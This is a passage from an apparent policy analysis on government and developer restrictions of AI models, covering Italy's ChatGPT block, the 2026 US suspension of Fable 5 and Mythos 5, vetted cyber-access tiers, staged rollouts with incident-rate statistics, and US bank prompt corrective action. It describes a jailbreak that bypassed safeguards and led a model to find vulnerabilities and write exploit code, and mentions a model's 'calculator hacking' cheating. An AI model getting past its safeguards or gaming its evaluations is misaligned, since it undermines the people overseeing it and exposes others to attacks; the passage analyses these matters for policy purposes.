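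Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the block as a natural experiment. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how Italian users changed with how the others changed over the same days:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

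The subtraction removes anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter.

The study became known for finding that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure measures only the chance that a user published a release, meaning a finished version of a program for others to download. On an average day 2.4 per cent of users who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the block cut this by about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

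A larger version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that paper a year later. It studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before and after the block. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to record productive activity in the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers' output did not change significantly, though they closed fewer issues (logged bugs and tasks).

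Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing the beginners down, or that the chatbot had distracted them. Either is plausible for the ChatGPT of 2023, but today's models write much better code, so losing access to one would probably reduce a programmer's output more. The study also covers only a few days, and rival tools such as GitHub Copilot remained available throughout. It provides little evidence that a brief, local block does serious economic damage, and little about the effects of a long one.

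The findings on circumvention are the same in both versions. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than their estimated level without the block. Over the week, they were about 21 points higher on average. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by roughly 9 per cent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so these findings don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT.

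A location-based block probably keeps out an office worker with a locked laptop much better than a hacker, because many employers forbid VPNs on office computers. That is acceptable when the fault affects ordinary users, as in Italy's privacy complaint. In the pathogen example, the block would be nearly useless because a poisoner would be willing to spend ten minutes installing a VPN.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

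In June 2026 the US government restricted two models by nationality, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone.

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said this affected under 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and only a small group of approved defenders could use it.

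On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive issued under export-control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

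The order took effect immediately. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A programmer, Willison (2026), ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable a minute later, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Anthropic's other models kept running.

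On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the public had gone without it for nearly three weeks. Some websites wrongly give 18 June as the date of its return.

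### Whether the order fitted the risk

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, officials feared that hostile actors could use such a jailbreak, and the administration was more generally worried about Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies misusing advanced models.

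Anthropic tested the examples in the Amazon report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. By this account, the technique added almost no risk. An attacker in Beijing who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

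Anthropic was defending its own product, but the finding is specific enough for others to check. The company also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government had a better argument than this one report. Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, and somebody else might have found a more dangerous method. Anthropic had disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress in brief testing towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Officials couldn't know on 12 June how the further tests would turn out, so a short pause while experts examined the report would have been defensible.

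Nationality is much harder to defend as the criterion. A jailbreak works just as well for an American, so a rule against foreigners does not stop any American attacker. It also blocks every harmless foreigner, including a nurse in Manchester who uses the model to plan shifts. A foreign intelligence service, the user the government feared most, could have used an American identity relatively easily.

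The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards to jailbreak and whose users Anthropic had already vetted. The government might have had separate reasons to keep that model from foreign organisations, but the Amazon report was not one of them. An order aimed at the reported fault would have excluded Mythos 5 and required Anthropic to route more of Fable 5's security-related coding work to Opus 4.8 until it had repaired the classifiers.

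Anthropic's eventual fix was very close to that. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one would affect many people. If programmers send 100 million harmless requests a day, wrongly flagging one more in every thousand would cause 100,000 extra interruptions. These are mild, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model, and they do far less harm than three weeks without Fable 5.

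Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, since every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. It has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
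- how easily others could discover it

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first point, which is effectively the same as marginal risk. Regulators could use such a scale to decide when a jailbreak justifies a restriction, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

### When nobody can check the criterion

The order was written as a partial restriction that let Americans keep using both models. It became a full suspension because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American. Any restriction that depends on a fact the developer cannot check will have the same result if it takes effect at once and the penalty for admitting the wrong person is serious, because the developer's only safe course is to admit nobody.

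A restriction by location would have avoided this. If the order had covered only people outside the United States, Anthropic could have filtered internet addresses that evening and left most American users connected. Some people abroad would have used VPNs to get around the filter, as happened in Italy. But the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, whose citizenship Anthropic could not determine from an internet address.

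Ordinary identity checks would not have been enough either. Gizmodo reported speculation that Anthropic could use its new checks to readmit people who proved they were US citizens. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, but many foreigners living in America have one. The company would have needed passports or birth certificates from a very large number of people, many of whom don't have them to hand. Corporate customers would have had to work out which of their own employees were citizens.

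Collecting those documents carries a risk, because a leak would expose people to fraud for years. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie of anyone who goes through its identity check, and that Anthropic can view the records but doesn't copy the images. This leaves fewer places to steal the images from, but a breach at Persona could expose many people's documents at once.

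The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Some will probably build them, if only to avoid another total suspension. It would be simpler for the regulator to ask the developer, before issuing an order, what it can already check and how long it would need to add other checks. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the order could leave access open to customers the developer has already vetted. The government did roughly this on 26 June, and could have done it two weeks earlier.

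The conditions for ending the restriction were unrelated to nationality. According to Sobhan, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. Customers abroad now have some reason to prefer a supplier that the US government cannot cut off, and that supplier may well have weaker safeguards.

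### Approved lists for security work

Restrictions on which groups may use a model work much better when the developer designs them before release. Anyone the developer has not yet checked continues without access, and nobody loses a service they were relying on.

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an approved list of organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

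So far as anyone knows, the list kept attackers out, but it also kept out nearly all defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for a place on the list. A large bank can lobby far more easily than a rural hospital, though the hospital may need the help more.

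To avoid choosing defenders one by one, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, a programme that admits people who pass identity checks and other tests of trustworthiness. In April the company began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that clear, objective criteria are fairer than deciding centrally who may defend themselves. Members in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

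Requiring a real name deters misuse somewhat, since the police can find the user, but it doesn't show what that person intends. Approved accounts are also worth stealing. Since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a physical security key, which, unlike a password, thieves can't get by tricking someone into typing it. Members without a key can still use ChatGPT but return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

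Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it reorganised its own scheme and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the scheme's three tiers.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
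| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An individual applying for the lowest tier needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's internal attack-testing team applying for the second tier must document the company's security programme and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a past test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier jointly with the US government. In the upper tiers, each organisation may also nominate only a limited number of users.

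Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. This is fair to an honest firm that sent the wrong certificate, but it gives a patient attacker many attempts unless reviewers compare each application with earlier ones.

Outside platforms are a weak point for both companies. OpenAI warns that it may know less about who is using a model and why when requests come through another company's service, and it may limit its more permissive models there. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using its access on behalf of clients.

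A developer can help more defenders without vetting them all by giving them only a model's results. Since August, large business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a malicious customer can't ask for an attack. Customers still receive a list of flaws, so the developer has to make sure that the code they submit is theirs. A narrowing order could suspend hospitals' direct use of a faulty model but let them keep receiving security repairs this way.

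These programmes would be a useful starting point for a regulator, because the developer already has a list of people whose identity and work it has checked. An order could, within hours, restrict a model to the people on that list. The government's request, also in June, that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners depended on that kind of list.

### Limits for minors

In October 2025 Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

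Character.AI had nearly four weeks to introduce an age check. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a combination of the company's own model and outside tools such as Persona. Such a system can sort most users by age and ask for ID only in doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a similar arrangement. Claude is for adults only, and users confirm their age when they sign up. If Anthropic later detects signs that a user is a minor, it disables the account until the user proves they are an adult through Yoti, an outside service.

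An age check that misses one teenager in ten is still useful because it protects the other nine. A check on attackers can't allow such errors, since one missed poisoner may be enough for a catastrophe. Mistaking an adult for a teenager also does less harm if the adult keeps some access. On Character.AI the adult loses one kind of chat until the mistake is corrected, while at Anthropic the adult loses the whole account. An order restricting a chatbot by age should therefore let the developer move users whose age is in doubt to a safer version while it checks them.

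## Ordering a staged rollout

An approved list can also be the first step towards a general release. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a model to successively larger groups, and each step depends on a test, a waiting period or an official's consent. A regulator can order a staged rollout when a developer whose last model caused trouble releases its next one, or when a developer brings back a model it has withdrawn.

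### The parts of a stage

Suppose a developer withdrew a chatbot because its filters had failed, and now says it has repaired them. An order might let the chatbot return in four stages.

| Stage | Who has access | Minimum length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hired testers and 20 vetted companies | 2 weeks | Testers find no jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request |
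| 2 | 1% of users, chosen at random | 2 weeks | At most one seriously harmful answer per million requests |
| 3 | 10% of users, chosen at random | 2 weeks | The same rate, with staff reading every flagged conversation |
| 4 | Everyone | None | None |

The order also has to list what the developer must record, such as harmful answers, successful jailbreaks, harmless requests that the filters blocked, and unusual tool calls.

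Rollout stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Two weeks is long enough for testers to attack a filter but far too short to learn whether teenagers become dependent on a companion app.

Regulators would also have to write most of the tests themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent criteria for accepting risk as an unsolved problem. Some test prompts should stay secret, because developers could tune a model to pass prompts they know. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, raised that worry in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

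The developer shouldn't decide alone when to move to the next stage, since it earns more with each one. An official has an incentive to delay, because people will blame the official for a disaster but rarely for an extra two weeks' wait. An order can restrain both by setting the conditions for each stage in advance and giving the official, say, five working days to object.

Software engineers already use automatic rules for going back a stage. In a canary release, they give a few users a new version and withdraw it if certain measurements go wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for AI agents, with triggers such as leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. In the example above, a serious jailbreak during stage 3 could return the chatbot to stage 1.

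A developer can return to an earlier stage only while it controls the weights. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI carried out the best-known early staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

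At each stage, OpenAI released a larger model that anyone could download. It could stop before the next stage, but it could not withdraw a model once people had downloaded it.

OpenAI used the nine months for research with outside partners. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. A second partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their causes.

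By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". That was weak reassurance, because the company could not watch what people did with downloaded copies and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The Cornell comparison was more useful because it measured what the next stage would add.

Other developers' work limited how much a longer delay could achieve. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one independent researcher who planned to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, then decided against it after talking to the company and others. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review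 that he applauded the intention but questioned whether GPT-2 had warranted the fanfare.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

In June 2026 the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is called Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

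OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

The preview began on 26 June. About 20 companies could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while ChatGPT users had to wait. OpenAI sent the government a list of names and received feedback on it. Its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. They planned to add more customers the following week, including some abroad.

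The public knows the government's reasons mostly from unnamed sources. One told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Kundu relays a report that the delay was meant to let US intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got access (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). These reasons concern what the model could do, not anything OpenAI had done wrong, so the preview was a precaution, though a regulator could use the same arrangement as a sanction.

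OpenAI's own tests were somewhat reassuring. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs in Firefox and Chromium, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The company accepted the preview but objected to making government approval the "long-term default". It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed to a short delay because that seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

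During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

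A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the request was voluntary in name only. That seems right, because OpenAI had seen Anthropic withdraw two models after a government directive two weeks earlier and had good reason to treat a request as an order.

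### What a quiet stage can show

If a stage passes without an incident, simple statistics show how much reassurance that gives. Suppose each of n uses independently has a probability p of causing an incident. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

95% upper bound on the incident rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above this bound, a stage with no incidents would happen less than one time in 20. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody had in a trial. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer needs about three million uses without an incident.

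To get a sense of scale from the GPT-5.6 preview, suppose 200 employees at each of the 20 companies made 50 requests a day for 13 days, for a total of 2.6 million requests. The last column of the table shows what each bound would permit after a general release, assuming a billion requests a day.

| Uses without an incident | Highest rate not ruled out | Incidents a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
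| 10,000 | 300 per million | 300,000 |
| 2.6 million (the assumed preview) | 1.2 per million | about 1,150 |
| 3 million | 1 per million | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 per 100 million | 10 |

A preview could therefore have no incidents and the launch could still be followed by more than a thousand a day. A clean preview gives useful reassurance about mildly misleading answers, but very little about help with a biological weapon.

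Even this bound assumes that monitoring catches every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If monitoring catches only half the incidents, the bound doubles to 2.3 per million.

The uses must also be independent of one another, which 50 requests from one employee are not. If the risk depends mainly on who the user is, the preview's sample size is its 4,000 users, not its 2.6 million requests. The rule then gives an upper bound of 3/4,000, or about one user in 1,300. At that rate, as many as 375,000 of 500 million users could cause an incident.

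A developer can learn more from a small stage by asking the model the same thing many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how often each test prompt produced a harmful answer, even when the usual answer was a refusal. They converted each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers could extend the line to a much larger release. If the worst of 100 prompts works 0.1 per cent of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 1 per cent of the time, the line predicts about 4.6 per cent for the worst of 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

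When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, and real attackers change their approach when one fails.

Developers can also find some faults before anyone outside has access. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. When the frequency of a kind of banned content later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

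The method also greatly underestimated a form of cheating called calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they found tools especially hard to imitate. They also left API and Codex traffic, the two routes open to customers in the GPT-5.6 preview, out of their main tests. A regulator could make replaying old conversations a condition for entering stage 1, since it takes little effort, but would still need live use to see how a model acts through tools.

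### Vetted partners as a sample

The rule of three applies only to people like those in the sample, and vetted companies are very unlike attackers. In the earlier example, one user in a million was a would-be attacker. Even if the 4,000 employees in the assumed preview were typical of the public, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.004, and vetting lowers it further. The preview would therefore almost certainly pass without misuse, with or without safeguards.

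Vetted partners are much better at revealing ordinary faults. A bank will soon notice if the model breaks its software, misreads its files or takes an action nobody requested. Partners also find safeguards that block too much. For example, a security team that cannot get help repairing its own code will complain within days. OpenAI said the preview would test for such overblocking, among other things.

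Skilled testers look for weaknesses deliberately, so they can find some that ordinary use would not reveal. Before the preview, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, and outside experts continued to attack the safeguards by hand during the preview. A jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but if testers find none, the rule of three gives no bound on how often attackers will succeed, because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of attackers' attempts.

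Testers who depend on the developer for access may also soften their findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access after a critical report. A regulator can learn little about safety from early users' enthusiasm. The day before GPT-5.6's release, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that many of the most positive reviews came from OpenAI's employees and that independent review was limited.

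Stage 2 admits a random 1 per cent of users because a developer cannot learn about misuse without admitting some people it has not vetted. With 500 million users, that stage would include 5 million people and about five attackers. If each attacker has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe over a year, spread evenly, the chance of a catastrophe during a two-week stage is about 2 per cent. Opening the model to everyone for those two weeks would raise it to 85 per cent. Even 2 per cent is a high risk to accept for this information, so stage 2 should begin only after testers have tried hard to break the safeguards.

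GPT-5.6 had no such stage. It went from approved customers to the general public in one step, so the first evidence about how unvetted people would misuse it came after everyone had access.

### The defenders' head start and the favoured firms

Even a stage that reveals nothing can help if defenders use the time. A company with early access can search its own software for flaws and fix them before attackers have the same model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders months to do this. The GPT-5.6 preview gave them 13 days, which is long enough to find many flaws but often too short to fix them and get customers to install the fixes.

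Defenders also lose their head start when another developer releases an equally capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A staging order that covers only one developer can't stop its competitors from cutting the head start short.

Early access also gives chosen firms a commercial advantage. A software company that gets a better coding model two weeks before its rivals can release a product first, even if it does no defensive work. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) warned that a system without published criteria or an appeal process invites discrimination. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly approves access for its own party's national committee before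 an election but not for the other party's.

Developers already favour some customers without government involvement. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, said of GPT-5.6 that he had been "testing it for months", so he had access long before the official preview. An order could make the selection fairer. A board independent of both the developer and the politicians in office could publish the entry requirements, choose at random when too many firms qualify, and give reasons to those it rejects. It could also reserve places for defenders with little influence, such as rural hospitals.

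### When staging only delays the risk

Staging reduces risk when somebody finds a fault during an early stage and the developer repairs it before the next one begins. If the model and its safeguards reach the public unchanged, and defenders have done nothing in the meantime, the delay only postpones the danger. A 13-day delay removes less than 4 per cent of the first year's exposure.

By that standard the GPT-5.6 preview probably did some good, but outsiders can't tell how much. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the government. The company could have fixed a dangerous weakness or just made a few adjustments to the filters. A regulator should publish a short account of what each stage found and what the developer changed, leaving out details that would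 help attackers.

Short delays do the developer relatively little harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, calls the first few weeks mostly "free", because other launch preparations need that time anyway. Longer delays do more harm as competitors catch up, and they don't stop the developer from working on its next model. For a fault in filters or tools, a few stages of two or three weeks should be enough to test a repair. For harm that builds up over months, the regulator should instead allow a wider release with a cap on use and keep measuring.

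Staging also gives a developer under sanction a reason to improve its model, since each stage it passes restores some of its income. But that incentive works only if the developer can pass by improving the model. So the regulator should let the release go ahead if two stages have ended without revealing a fault and it has no new test to run.

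## Bank activity restrictions and brokered-deposit curbs compared

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, no rule set out in advance which faults would lead to which limits. American bank supervisors have such a rule, called prompt corrective action. A bank whose capital falls below set levels automatically faces some restrictions, and its regulator can add others from a list that Congress wrote. A related law restricts weak banks' use of brokered deposits, which a third party places with a bank on other people's behalf.

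### Five categories of capital

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans and other assets and owes $940 million, mostly to depositors. Its capital is $60 million. If borrowers fail to repay $25 million, the capital drops to $35 million. Depositors are safe until losses use up the capital. After that, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 for each depositor from a fund that banks pay into.

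Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets in two ways:

leverage ratio = tier 1 capital / average total assets

risk-based ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money. Risk weighting counts an ordinary business loan in full but a safe asset, such as a US government bond, at little or nothing. Regulators calculate the risk-based ratio three times, using a strict definition of capital (common equity tier 1), a slightly looser one (tier 1) and a broad one (total capital). The FDIC's regulation *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) sets these levels.

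| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

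A bank must meet all four figures to count as well or adequately capitalised. In the example, the loss cuts the leverage ratio from 6 per cent to about 3.6 per cent, so the bank is undercapitalised even if it meets the other three figures. The fifth category, critically undercapitalised, covers any bank whose tangible equity (roughly its tier 1 capital) is 2 per cent or less of its total assets. The largest banks must meet an extra ratio, and some small banks may instead use a single leverage ratio, under a rule that the FDIC revised with effect from 1 July 2026.

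A bank under a formal order to maintain a particular level of capital cannot count as well capitalised, however high its capital ratios are.

### Automatic and discretionary measures

Some limits start as soon as a bank has notice of its category, while others apply only if the regulator chooses to impose them. The due date of the bank's regular financial report counts as notice, so the automatic limits can begin without a decision by any official.

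| Category | Automatic limits | What the regulator may add |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalised | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised | Treatment as if one category lower, if the bank is in an unsafe condition |
| Undercapitalised | No dividends, a repair plan, a stop on growth, and approval for expansion | Any measure from the list for the next category, if necessary |
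| Significantly undercapitalised | The same, plus limits on senior executives' pay | At least one of a list that includes selling shares, shrinking, ending a risky activity and replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | The same, plus FDIC approval for unusual transactions | Further limits on activities, then closure or a documented alternative |

The repair plan is due within 45 days, and the regulator generally has 60 days to accept or reject it. Under the U.S. Code, the plan must set out the steps the bank will take, the capital it will reach each year, and the types and levels of activity it will carry on. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets, which could be almost $49 million for the bank in the example. A bank that fails to produce an acceptable plan faces the stricter rules for significantly undercapitalised banks.

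The regulator has limited freedom even over the discretionary measures, because it has to justify leaving one out. It must make a significantly undercapitalised bank raise capital or merge, restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, unless the regulator determines that a measure would not help.

Regulators can also act on faults unrelated to capital, such as poor management. According to the FDIC's staff manual, *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), the bank normally has at least 14 days to respond to a notice that the FDIC intends to downgrade it. If the bank asks for a hearing, one should begin within 30 days, and a decision follows within 60 days after the record closes. The FDIC and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, finalised a definition of "unsafe and unsound practices" in August 2026, according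 to the Indiana Bankers Association's *E-News 8-28-26* (2026). A clearer definition should make such downgrades easier to predict.

### Limits on a weak bank's activities

An undercapitalised bank may not buy an interest in another company, open a branch or start a new line of business without approval. The regulator can approve a step only if it has accepted the bank's repair plan, the bank is carrying out that plan, and the step would help the plan succeed. The FDIC's board can also approve a step directly. Low risk alone would not be enough for a farm lender, for example, to start issuing credit cards.

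The bank can continue its existing business, but its total assets may not grow from one quarter to the next unless the growth fits an accepted plan and capital is rising fast enough relative to assets. Without this limit, a bank could get around the rule on new business by greatly expanding the business it already ran badly.

The regulator can also make a significantly undercapitalised bank alter, reduce or end any existing activity that poses excessive risk to the bank itself.

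Critically undercapitalised banks face more restrictions. Without the FDIC's written approval, they may not make major transactions outside the usual course of business, lend for heavily indebted deals, significantly change their accounting methods, pay excessive salaries or bonuses, or pay interest that pushes their funding costs well above local rates. A bank close to failure has a strong incentive to take large risks or reward insiders, and these limits block the most obvious ways of doing so.

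The restrictions on these banks also have a time limit. Within 90 days of a bank entering the category, the regulator must either appoint a receiver to take it over or, with the FDIC's agreement, document why another course is better. A decision to take another course lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank's capital is still critically low in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are solvent and recovering.

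### How well it worked

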